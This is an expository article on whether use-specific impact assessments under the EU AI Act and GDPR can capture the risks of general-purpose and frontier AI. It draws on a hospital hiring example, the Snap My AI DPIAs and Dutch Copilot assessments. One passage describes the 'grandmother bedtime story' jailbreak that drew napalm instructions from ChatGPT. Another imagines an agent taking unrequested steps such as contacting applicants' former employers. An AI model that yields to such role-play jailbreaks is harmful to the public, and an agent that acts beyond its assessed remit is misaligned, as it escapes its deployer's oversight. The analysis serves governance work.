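# Whether impact assessments built for a single use can identify the risks of general-purpose and frontier AI

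## What a use-specific impact assessment is and how it finds risks

An impact assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured examination, usually written, of how the system may affect people. It is normally use-specific, meaning that it covers one system that an organisation wants to use for one stated purpose in one setting, such as a city's software for deciding who receives housing benefit. European Union law requires some organisations to carry out such assessments, and an international standard gives guidance on how to do so. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are harder to assess this way because the same model can write software, summarise a medical file and rank job applicants, and its makers did not build it for any one of these uses. Whether a use-specific assessment can find the dangers of such a model depends largely on how the assessment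 works.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces part of the EU AI Act (the Union's 2024 law on AI), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider usually knows more about the software, while the deployer usually knows more about the setting where it will be used. Affected persons are the people or groups the use may affect, whether or not they use the system themselves.

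### Origins and main forms

Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali* traces impact assessment to the United States of the mid-twentieth century, where political bodies examined how particular technologies would affect the environment. The legislator set only the goal, and the regulated organisation had to work out the effects of its own activity. That division of labour remains, so an assessment contains only the risks its assessor thought of.

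Privacy impact assessment came next and became an important tool in the mid-1990s, according to Mantelero (2024) in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. Human rights impact assessment is about as old, but it spread only after the UN Human Rights Council endorsed a set of guiding principles for business in 2011, according to Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*. Companies have mainly used it after trouble had already started, as with a mine in Eritrea, one of Mantelero's examples. Lasek-Markey and Hogan also report the legal scholar Alina Wernick's view that all these assessments follow one legal pattern, which lawmakers copy from field to field. In her view, they copy its difficulties too: outcomes are uncertain, the parties want different things, and precautions have to come at the right time.

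Use-specific impact assessments for AI take four main forms. An algorithmic impact assessment examines how an automated decision system, often one in a public office, affects the people it makes decisions about. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template*, a DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals and set out the measures against them. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system, which here means a system for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as grading students, recruiting staff or rating credit. ISO/IEC 42005, which the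 International Organization for Standardization published in May 2025 (ISO, 2025), guides organisations in judging how AI systems and their foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society.

A DPIA and a FRIA can cover the same use. Cyber Security 360's *DPIA, LIA e FRIA* gives the example of selecting job candidates, and warns that different departments may describe one process several times in different terms. A DPIA covers how processing personal data affects the people whose data it is, but a FRIA covers the harm that a system used in a given process could do to anyone's fundamental rights, even if the system handles no personal data.

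Mantelero rejects the argument, made by some while the Act was being drafted, that the DPIA made the FRIA superfluous, because he finds that in practice DPIAs give minimal attention to rights other than data protection. He sees the same method in both. The assessor works before the use begins, judges it by people's rights instead of trading harms off against economic gains, relies on expert judgement throughout, and repeats the assessment as circumstances change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now lets a deployer include parts of its DPIA in the FRIA or cross-refer to them, but it did not change what the FRIA must contain.

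### The contents of an Article 27 assessment

There are six of these contents, set out in points (a) to (f) of the official text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page. They are easiest to follow with a case in hand. Suppose that a public hospital wants software to rank applications for nursing posts. (The case is invented. The hospital is public because Article 27 binds mainly public bodies and private providers of public services and, by the timetable in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, not before 2 December 2027.)

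Under point (a), the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose. In law, the intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The hospital writes that the software scores each application against the advertisement, that a personnel officer reads the thirty highest-scoring of about 400, and that the officer invites ten people to interview. This description already shows that no one reads the applications that score lower.

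Under point (b), the hospital states how long and how often it will use the software. It plans to use it for a year, across some forty vacancies, which means about 16,000 applications. A nurse who needs work will probably apply more than once, and the same software will score her each time. An error that looked like bad luck in one round would then affect her applications all year.

Point (c) covers the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect "in the specific context". This includes all applicants, but the process described under (a) suggests narrower groups. Because the software reads employment histories and qualifications, the hospital has reason to consider applicants whose records look unusual, such as nurses who trained abroad and hold diplomas with unfamiliar titles, parents who stopped work for some years, and people who had long periods of illness.

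Point (d) covers the specific risks of harm to those categories, and the deployer must take into account what the provider has disclosed about the system. Suppose the provider has disclosed that it trained the software on past hiring decisions. The deployer can then identify specific risks to the groups listed under (c). If earlier recruiters disliked career gaps, the software may rank mothers below thirtieth place. If they rarely hired nurses from abroad, it may underrate foreign diplomas.

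Point (e) is a description of human oversight, in line with the instructions for use. The hospital decides that the officer will also read twenty randomly chosen applications from the lower ranks of each round and may move anyone up. Point (f) covers what happens if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaints. The hospital names a manager who can switch off the software, promises to reread the affected applications by hand, and gives rejected applicants an address to write to. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on the market. Agenda Digitale describes the whole process as a self-assessment with no compulsory outside check, so no one else is required to identify risks that the hospital missed.

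Each answer narrows the next one. If the hospital wanted to use the same software, unchanged, to choose staff for redundancy, the groups under (c) would be employees, the harm under (d) would be the loss of a livelihood, and twenty random readings would look like a weak safeguard. The assessor derives the list of risks from the purpose and the people affected. This is the method's strength, because once the assessment has identified a nurse with a foreign diploma as someone affected, it is easy to ask what a ranking could do to her.

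As worded, point (d) covers risks to the categories that the deployer identified under (c), so it leaves out risks to any group missing from (c). For example, if the software regularly prefers weaker nurses, patients may suffer, but a hospital that listed only applicants under (c) has nowhere under (d) to record this risk.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a capability, a failure or a misuse, and harm is the damage that follows when the hazard takes effect. In the hospital example, the hazard is the software's tendency to mark down applicants for career gaps, and the harm is that a qualified nurse loses an interview because of it. Article 3 of the Act defines neither word, but its definition of a "serious incident" in effect lists grave harms: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach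 of the duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 3 legally defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but gives no method for combining the two. This causes little difficulty for a recruitment tool, since the hospital can count how often the software passes over foreign-trained nurses and has a fair idea of what a lost interview means. It is harder when the harm is enormous and nobody has seen it happen. A catastrophic hazard is one that could kill or injure very many people, or do comparable damage, in one event or chain of events, and its probability may be tiny or unknown. Mantelero considers it good practice for assessors to state how confident they are in their judgements, how good their evidence is, and how far the experts agree.

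An assessor has to set out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm. For example, the software marks down gaps in employment, so a mother is ranked fiftieth, and she gets no interview because the officer reads only the first thirty applications. A written causal path like this, from a model's capability or behaviour to a specific harm, is called a risk scenario. In a use-specific assessment, the assessor can take most of the steps from the deployer's own process.

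### Three assumptions and where they come under strain

A use-specific impact assessment assumes that the purpose is known, that somebody can name the affected people, and that it is done before the use begins.

Purpose matters most, since everything else follows from the description of the process. The Act looks beyond the provider's intentions to reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it defines such misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, so it still requires one. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* observes that intended purpose is a concept from product safety law that does not fit ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot well. Mantelero writes that AI products usually affect a limited range of rights,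 but that large language models (the text-producing models behind such assistants) are a partial exception, because their many uses could affect every fundamental right.

A general-purpose model does not always complicate the assessment. A hospital that uses one only to rank applications can fill in all six points much as before. This is harder for the model's provider and for a hospital that gives its staff a chat assistant to use however they find helpful. Assessments of single uses can also miss cumulative effects, which are small in each use but large when many uses come together. If hundreds of employers rank applicants with one model, the nurse with the foreign diploma may lose out at all of them, while each employer's assessment covers only its own vacancies.

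According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a FRIA aims to identify specific risks to the individuals or groups "likely to be affected". In recruitment, these people are easy to identify because most of them have applied for the job. They can be harder to identify for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. If such a model helped an intruder take over the controls of a waterworks, the victims would be whoever drank the water, and nothing in any deployment record would lead an assessor to them. The assessor could enter "the public" under point (c), but unlike the foreign diploma, that entry would not point to a particular risk.

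The Act calls dangers of this order "systemic risks". These risks are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. They have a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on matters such as public health, security or society as a whole. They can also spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to the businesses that build on it and use it. One way to look for them is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, before or after release, and is not tied to any one deployment.

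The remaining assumption is about timing. Article 27 requires the assessment before deployment and applies the duty to the first use. There are good reasons to assess first. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written by the civil-society legal centre ECNL with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says the assessment must inform the decision to deploy and not merely justify it afterwards. The deployer must also update the information when it considers that any of the six contents has changed. For the hospital this is probably enough, because new versions of the software and new kinds of vacancy arrive slowly enough for someone to notice.

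It may not be enough for an AI agent, a system in which a model plans, acts through tools such as a browser or an e-mail account, observes the result and continues with little human direction. Told to fill the night shifts, an agent might look up applicants on social media, write to their former employers, or move other people's interviews to make room. The hospital listed none of these steps under (a) and none of the former employers under (c), so an agent also makes the assumptions about purpose and people less reliable. Timing is the more basic problem. The agent chooses its steps during the run, after the assessment is complete, so the deployer can update the document only after noticing what the agent did.

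## Choosing what to assess: a use, a system or a model

Someone has to decide what the assessment is about before the hospital can fill in any of the six points. Suppose the hospital buys access to a general-purpose model and uses it both to rank applications for nursing posts and to run a chat assistant that all staff may use as they like. The assessor could examine the ranking alone, which is a use. She could examine the chat assistant, which has as many uses as the staff can think of. It is a system, meaning a model together with the instructions, filters and tools that make it a product. Or she could examine the model underneath both.

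Assessing the use draws attention to particular people, such as the nurse with the foreign diploma, but leaves out whatever has no bearing on the ranking. If the same model can also explain how to make a bomb, the personnel office has no reason to find out. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes the same distinction. Safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. It uses "upstream" safety for the usual focus of work on frontier models, which is matters beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or produce harmful content.

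Assessing the system shows how well its safeguards work, but those safeguards can hide risks in the underlying model. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) describes how ChatGPT users posted prompts online that got around the chatbot's rules. One user obtained a recipe for napalm by asking it to play a late grandmother telling a bedtime story. According to the paper, OpenAI answered each such prompt with a "hand-patch", code that blocked that prompt but left the underlying problem in place. An assessor who tried the grandmother prompt after the patch would have recorded a refusal, even though the model could still produce the recipe, as could another company's product built on the same model without the patch.

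Assessing the model would reveal that ability but would leave out the people affected. An assessor cannot learn from a model's test results that a personnel officer reads only the first thirty applications.

### Why product-safety law starts from a purpose

European product-safety law has good reason to assess products by their use. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must follow one European standard when selling the fabric for roads and another when selling it for dams, because a failure has different consequences in each place. Whether a product is good enough also depends on its purpose. EU rules on diagnostic devices define performance as a device's ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer claims. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres too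 tall for the competitions the buyer had bought it for.

The drafters of the AI Act adopted this scheme. In the drafts that Boine and Rolnick examined, a system's intended purpose helped determine whether it counted as high-risk, how accurate it had to be and how long its operator had to keep records. It also kept testing affordable, because tests only had to cover what the purpose required. Boine and Rolnick suggest that for a program that sorts job applications, a check for bias against protected groups might be enough.

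They object that the scheme depends on a system's purpose being set before the system is built. The draft required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design and to choose data that suited the people on whom the system would be used. The maker of a general-purpose system does not know who those people will be. It also cannot meet the requirements for every possible use in advance, because there are too many uses, and using separate data and methods for each would defeat the point of a general system. A manufacturer can make fabric for roads and fabric for dams on separate production lines, but OpenAI could not do the equivalent for GPT-4.

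Passing the duty to the deployer does not solve the problem either. A deployer would need access to the training data and technical information about the model to meet the requirements, and in most cases would also have to train the model further for the task. Boine and Rolnick point out that many deployers of high-risk systems are schools, courts and emergency services, which seldom have the means to do this. They expect some to ignore the rules and others to avoid such systems.

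Boine and Rolnick criticized the European Parliament's draft of June 2023. Part of their criticism is out of date because the final Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models (see "The EU AI Act: assessing models for systemic risk and uses for effects on rights"). But their point about the order of events still applies to any assessment that begins with an intended purpose, including the FRIA.

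They also deny that harm depends on a sensitive setting. Lawyers used GPT-4 to help write their briefs and submitted case law that it had made up, and ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement. In another of their examples, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model, which then suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons. This case exposes a problem with purpose-based assessment, but it does not quite support the argument, because the model was a specialised tool with a clear and respectable purpose. It shows that even when a model has an intended purpose, that purpose can mislead an assessor.

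### The case for assessing uses

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) start from measurement and return to uses as the thing to assess. They compare general-purpose AI with programs that developers build for one task, usually to predict a particular outcome. They find that evaluations of a task-specific program can have a clear target, a proper scope and reproducible results.

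Suppose the hospital had bought a program that could only rank applications. Its developers trained it on past applications with known outcomes, so its target is to predict those outcomes. An evaluator can hold back a thousand past applications from the training and count how often the program predicts their outcomes correctly. The scope is bounded because the program will only receive applications for nursing posts. A second evaluator using the same thousand applications and counting method should get the same figure.

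These properties allow a clean measurement even when the target is a poor one. If the hospital's earlier recruiters undervalued foreign diplomas, a program that copies their decisions exactly will get a perfect score, so the assessor still has to ask who is affected.

According to Wang and colleagues, none of these three properties holds for a general-purpose model. Developers train language models chiefly to predict missing words, but how well a model does this is of little interest in itself. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that often look little like the work people give to models. The input can be anything a person types. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt and on fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), so one model can behave very differently on what seems to be the same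 task. A high score for reasoning is thus weak evidence that the model will rank nurses fairly.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that lawmakers can cover programs for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening with one set of rules, because all of them help someone make a decision about a person and so raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. The uses of general-purpose models don't share concerns in this way. When a model writes a children's story, people worry about unsuitable content and creative rights. When it drafts a contract, they worry about invented facts and client secrets, and when it writes code, they worry about security holes. The features these uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and rules based on such features turn out "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A threshold for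 computing power could miss a bot that spreads misinformation but took little computing power to train, and catch a harmless climate model.

Companies can also avoid technical rules by changing their methods. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random and may be at least as risky. Rules about uses and consequences are harder to avoid this way because they apply whatever method a company uses.

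Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a similar view in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The comparison works well for ordinary tasks. An e-mail asking staff to confirm their bank details may come from the payroll office or from a thief, and a model asked to draft it has little information to distinguish between the two.

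Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at the technology itself as a last resort, on three conditions: rules about uses are demonstrably impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the costs. One of their examples is catastrophic harm, such as an engineered pandemic, because a remedy after the event may come too late.

This exception is in tension with Wang and colleagues' doubts about testing. They criticise a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, because it would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, without considering how people would use it. Yet a rule meant to stop dangerous models before release needs some way to identify them, and Wang and colleagues trust indirect signs, such as computing power, least. Their argument about rankings and contracts does not settle whether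 tests of a model can identify the danger. That depends on the evidence covered in "Finding hazards from what a model can do".

### The case for assessing the model

*Auditing large language models* (2023) calls the choice between auditing models and auditing applications a false dichotomy, because some risks can only be dealt with in the application while others, such as those from the sourcing of training data, are best managed upstream. A hospital cannot inspect the billions of words behind its chat assistant, let alone replace them, but the provider can. The paper proposes three kinds of audit, covering the organisation that develops the model, the model itself and the products built on it. An audit of the organisation examines how it develops software and controls quality, which no test of the model would reveal.

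One argument for assessing the model is that some hazards exist before anyone deploys it. Boine and Rolnick observe that GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, without OpenAI having trained it to do so, probably because its training text described chess games. They add that providers regularly discover abilities they did not expect. Playing chess is harmless, but a model could also have an unexpected ability to design a toxin, which would be missing from its statement of purpose too. That ability could matter as soon as the provider released the model or someone stole it, so an assessor who waited for a deployment would start too late.

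The other argument for assessing the model is that products built on it can inherit its defects. A few providers supply the models for many products, and Wang and colleagues note that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how its makers built it. If a model rates unfamiliar diplomas too low, every recruitment product built on it may do the same. Testing the model once could reveal a defect that hundreds of deployers would otherwise have to find separately, and many of them would not look for it.

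Products do not always inherit a model's defects, though, because fine-tuning and prompting can weaken a defect or make it worse. The same sensitivity led Wang and colleagues to distrust scores for models. A defect in the model is a good reason to check the products built on it, but finding none does not show that any of those products is free of defects. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) similarly accepts that many safety measures belong in the product or its setting, and argues only that some belong in the model and that blanket statements either way do not help.

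An assessor who chooses to assess a model must still decide which models the assessment covers. ESM3, for example, can do many different tasks, all within protein biology. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include a requirement about language, which leaves ESM3's status under the AI Act unclear. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission drop this requirement, make an exception to it, or add a test for models that are general within a specialised field. Without such a change, a model that may pose serious biological hazards could fall outside an assessment scheme because it does not work with ordinary language.

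### Binding a model to a purpose

Boine and Rolnick, and Wang and colleagues, assume that a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want the law to require one. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for a stated purpose and may not then use them in ways incompatible with that purpose. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024) proposes extending this rule to models, so that anyone may train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected.

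Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example is a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings for research. The researchers train a model to predict depression or anxiety from speech, and neither the recordings nor the model identifies any patient. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on people who telephone to apply for a policy. The GDPR does not restrict the transfer, because the model contains only anonymous data. It does cover the insurer's prediction about each caller, but callers often have to consent to get a policy. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the model is a risk as soon as it exists, because someone could apply it to anyone's speech, including that of people who gave no data.

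Under their remedy, a developer would trace the original purpose of the data collection and, before training, assess what others might do with the model, including unintended uses. If the assessment found high-risk uses, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. A supervisory authority would decide whether the developer could publish a registered model for anyone to download. It could instead order "hosted access", under which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and admits only suitable users.

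The rule works well for the voice model. There is one data set with one purpose, insurance is plainly outside that purpose, and hosted access would let the university refuse the insurer. Applying the rule identifies a danger that the hospital's own assessment would miss, because an assessment of psychiatric care would not consider insurance customers.

The rule would also forbid many uses that few people object to. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, by Funta and Kohlenz, notes that companies rarely collect sales data, such as transaction histories, explicitly to train models, but often want to reuse them for prediction. On a strict reading, a shop could not train a model on old receipts to forecast demand. The hospital's ranking program would be doubtful too, because earlier applicants sent in their papers to get a job, not to train software. How much the rule forbids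 depends on how closely the purposes must match. The definition in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* requires the same purposes, while *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), the same pair's German version of the proposal, requires compatible ones. They leave the choice between the two standards to future research, although they consider the GDPR's own compatibility test much too vague.

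The proposal is harder to apply to a chatbot. Its training text comes from millions of web pages written to sell shoes, argue about football or explain a recipe. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require a developer to prove the original purpose of the data, but they describe GPT-3 as a case where nobody can trace the individual steps of data processing any more. A strict reading of their rule would therefore prohibit most chatbots. A provider might reply that it collected the text to build a general assistant. If the authority accepted that as a purpose, the rule would permit almost everything and leave the assessor with the problem she started with.

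Enforcement would be difficult even with a narrower purpose. If a provider registers its chatbot for "help with writing", a personnel officer could paste in ten job applications, ask which are the best written, and invite those applicants to interview. A teacher might ask the same question about ten practice letters. To distinguish the two uses, the provider would have to scan private conversations and guess what people meant to do with the answers. Controlling use through hosted access is more practical when the customer is a company that has to describe its product before it can connect. Hosted access gives the provider no control over copies of a model that people have downloaded, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that developers can hardly recall them.

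In the abstract of a later version, which The Living Library reproduces, they write that powerful AI models often make purpose limitation "impossible to enforce". They mean the existing rule for data, and they propose applying the limit to models instead. This is an improvement for specialised models with a traceable history, but the same difficulty remains for a chatbot. A developer can still adopt one part of the proposal, listing a model's unintended uses before training it and publishing the list, whether or not any law binds the model to a purpose.

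### Which object suits which question

An assessor can usually choose by asking whether her findings would change if the same model went into a different product. She should assess the use or the system if they would change, and the model if they would stay much the same.

| Question | What to assess | What else to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Should we use this software for this decision, and whom could it harm? | The use | The provider's test results and list of known defects |
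| Can we give this assistant to staff or the public with its present filters and tools? | The system | A list of likely uses, and results of tests with the filters off |
| What could anyone do with this model, and which defects might products inherit? | The model | Checks on products after fine-tuning |
| May we take a model made for one purpose and use it for another? | The new use | A record of the model's first purpose and of where its training data came from |

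The hospital can work through the first row for its ranking of applicants and the second for its chat assistant. It lacks the access and specialists to work through the third on its own, so it has to ask the provider which tests it ran and what the results were.

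## Describing the uses of a system that has no fixed use

The hospital's personnel office can describe what its ranking software is used for in two sentences. An accurate description of the chat assistant's use would be "whatever a member of staff types into it", and nobody can tell from that who might be harmed. Companies and public bodies have still assessed such products, often with forms that assume a particular purpose.

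### A classroom test of three forms

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested whether existing forms work less well when a product's use is open-ended. They divided 38 students from a university AI ethics course into teams of three or four. In each team, one student played a machine learning scientist, another a product manager, and the rest represented the product's users or, in one version, job applicants.

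Every team read a paragraph about a fictional company whose model could hold lifelike video conversations. Half of the teams read that the product was general-purpose and that users would log in, describe the character they wanted to meet and talk about anything. The other half read that the company was fine-tuning the same model to conduct first interviews with job candidates.

Each team then filled in one of three forms. The US federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council and Canada's Treasury Board designed theirs for public bodies that want to automate decisions. Microsoft designed its form for its own product teams. The Canadian form scores the answers to closed questions, and the score determines which safeguards an agency must adopt. Microsoft's form consists mostly of free text, and one part covers unintended uses, including misuse.

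Before and after filling in the form, each student chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness, safety or privacy, and named three issues that the developers should address. Half of the students chose a different value the second time. The interview group chose fairness more often, while the general-purpose group tended to choose safety or human autonomy. Even before filling in the form, the students had named deepfakes, violent content and users who trust a wrong answer as risks of the open-ended product.

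The forms influenced which risks students added. Five students listed stereotyping after using Microsoft's form, and no user of another form did. Several who used the American form, the only one with a question about under-18s, began to worry about children. When a product has no fixed purpose from which to derive risks, assessors rely partly on the form's questions, so they can easily miss a risk that no question covers.

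Students in the general-purpose group complained that parts of all three forms did not apply to their product. They said this most often about the Canadian form, which has a section on the system's desired end use. One student wrote that the form seemed to suit someone who both builds a model and applies it in one field, and worked less well for "a model that could be used in many domains". Another found some of Microsoft's single-choice questions hard to answer, such as the one on the role of humans, because several options could apply. A student using the American form reported that the team had made many assumptions about use cases. An assessor who makes such assumptions can complete the form, but the answers then describe a narrower product than the one being assessed.

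The experiment was small. It took place in a single 80-minute online class, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. The students were playing roles and had only a paragraph to go on. Several complained that they knew too little about the product, which may have as much to do with the exercise as with the forms. The general-purpose group's average concern about generative AI rose from 3.89 to 4.37 on a five-point scale, compared with a rise from 4.11 to 4.26 in the interview group, but being more worried is not the same as identifying more risks. Without a list of correct answers, the study could not show which group overlooked more. (For experiments on that question, see "Listing possible harms, and how many of them assessors foresee".)

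### Snap's five assessments of one chatbot

A month before the class, on 27 February 2023, Snap had launched a real chatbot of this kind, My AI, for paying subscribers to its messaging app Snapchat. My AI used OpenAI's GPT technology and became available to all British users on 19 April. Snap wrote five DPIAs of it, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later investigated.

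According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the first four DPIAs all gave the same example of how My AI is used, in which a user asks where to find the best Mexican food in town and the chatbot recommends local restaurants. This use is realistic and may well be common. It leads an assessor to consider what happens to the user's location, but gives no reason to consider what happens when a fifteen-year-old tells the chatbot about an illness.

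The ICO provisionally concluded that these four versions did not properly describe the sensitive data that users might share, or assess the risks to users aged 13 to 17. In the first two, Snap noted that the risks were worse for this age group but included no extra measures to protect it. The ratings in the risk tables were single words with no reasoning given. All four versions recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which Snap later said was a clerical error that nobody had noticed.

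Usage figures that Snap later gave the ICO show why the omission mattered. In March 2023, people aged 13 to 17 made up about 25.5% of the British subscribers who used Snapchat on an average day. Between 1 March and 18 April, when only subscribers had My AI, this age group made up about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users. Teenagers were evidently keener on the chatbot than other subscribers, which the restaurant example could not have revealed.

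In October 2023 the ICO threatened to stop Snap from processing British users' data for My AI. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) reports that Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain as of May. Snap submitted its fifth DPIA in November.

The fifth version dealt with the missing list of uses by describing how the system worked. Snap set out step by step what happened to a text message, a picture answered with text, and a picture answered with another picture. It stated which data went to OpenAI and which went to Microsoft, the supplier of the advertisements. Since users could type anything, Snap accepted that messages might contain data on health, sexual orientation, religion, politics or crimes. It also noted that users might mention other people, who had never chosen to interact with My AI.

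Snap derived seven risks from this description, including misleading or harmful answers, unauthorised access to conversations, and teenagers relying on the chatbot for emotional support. It gave reasons for its ratings of each risk's likelihood and severity and for rejecting other possible safeguards. It then went through the 15 principles of the ICO's code for online services that children use. The measures for teenagers included passing each user's age range to OpenAI and making the chatbot refuse to write school essays.

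Describing the flow of data suits a DPIA because a message takes much the same path whatever it contains. That description is less useful for harms that depend on what someone does with the answer. None of the seven risks, as the ICO lists them, involves a user who sets out to harm someone else, even though the ICO had pointed Snap to a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that language models could make cyber criminals more capable.

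The ICO accepted the fifth DPIA in May 2024 but did not endorse its conclusions. For example, Snap had considered whether people would confide more in a chatbot than in a search engine, and predicted that users would "if anything" be more tentative. The ICO did not decide whether this was reasonable, although it cited Snap's own log of problem responses as evidence that My AI was handling data on users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. It was enough for the ICO that Snap had considered the question and recorded its reasoning. A DPIA can therefore comply with the law and still contain a wrong prediction about how people will use the product.

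### Copilot in the Dutch public sector

The Dutch government tried two kinds of assessment on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot summarises meetings, drafts texts and finds information in an organisation's files. SLM Rijk, the team that manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, carried out a DPIA. It also began a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which covers rights other than privacy. The law did not require a FRAIA for Copilot, but the team wanted to gain experience with the method.

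SLM Rijk's December 2024 memo, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA*, reports that the DPIA found four high risks, mainly because Microsoft was not open enough about how it processed personal data. People could not properly exercise their right to see the data held about them, and organisations could not make sure the data were accurate. These problems affected every use of Copilot, so the assessors could find them without knowing what civil servants would ask it to do.

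The team stopped the FRAIA before completing it. SLM Rijk concluded that the existing form was less suitable for a general-purpose system, and decided to look for additional methods and for guidance from the European Commission and the Dutch regulator. The memo attributes the difficulty to the nature and complexity of this type of AI, but does not list the questions that caused trouble. A likely reason is that effects on rights such as equal treatment depend on the decision the output is used for, and Copilot might be used to summarise anything from the minutes of a budget meeting to a complaint against an employee.

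The Dutch experience supports the students' complaint. Its assessors were professionals and the product existed, so two of the objections to the classroom study do not apply, but it is still only one attempt with one form.

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, commissioned a DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot for its members, covering use by employees and adult students. SURF then advised against using Copilot for the time being (PONT Data&Privacy, *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now*, 2024). After Microsoft had made or promised changes, the assessors published Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), which lists two medium risks and nine low ones. One medium risk was that Copilot's answers might contain wrong or incomplete personal data, and the other was that Microsoft kept pseudonymised data about the use of the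 service for 18 months. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026), by Microsoft's Kimmijser, reports that both remained after a further reassessment in May 2026.

Privacy Company's low risk ratings apply only to institutions that take the recommended measures, and each institution must decide for itself which work and learning tasks it can permit. With the central assessment, individual schools do not have to investigate Microsoft's data processing, but each must describe its own uses. This division of labour is sensible if the school knows how to write such a description.

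### Restricting uses, or choosing typical ones

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on consultations with more than 60 companies. Most of these companies consider both intended and unintended uses in their assessments, but many find it hard to anticipate all the risks. General-purpose models have too many uses, and the setting can change when new people start using a system or existing users find new things to do with it. Likelihood is especially hard to estimate, because a company may know that a harmful use is possible without knowing how often it will occur. The report gives no exact counts for these answers, and companies that take part in discussions of AI governance are probably better prepared than most.

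One response is to permit fewer uses. At the end of 2024, SLM Rijk advised against general use of Copilot but let manageable pilots continue. A pilot could count as manageable if, for example, it had enough internal supervision, involved no prohibited or high-risk uses, and had no use case aimed at processing personal data. The ICO (2024) took a similar approach to its own use of Copilot. Its draft DPIA covered only a pilot with about 30 users, who were in close contact with the project team, and the ICO planned to revise the document before any wider rollout.

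The hospital could do the same by allowing its assistant only for drafting letters and summarising policies. The assessor could then examine those two uses, provided that staff kept to them. Even careful staff might unknowingly break a rule against processing personal data, because Copilot can draw on any internal file the user has permission to open. A request to summarise last week's meetings, for example, may bring up a colleague's sick leave.

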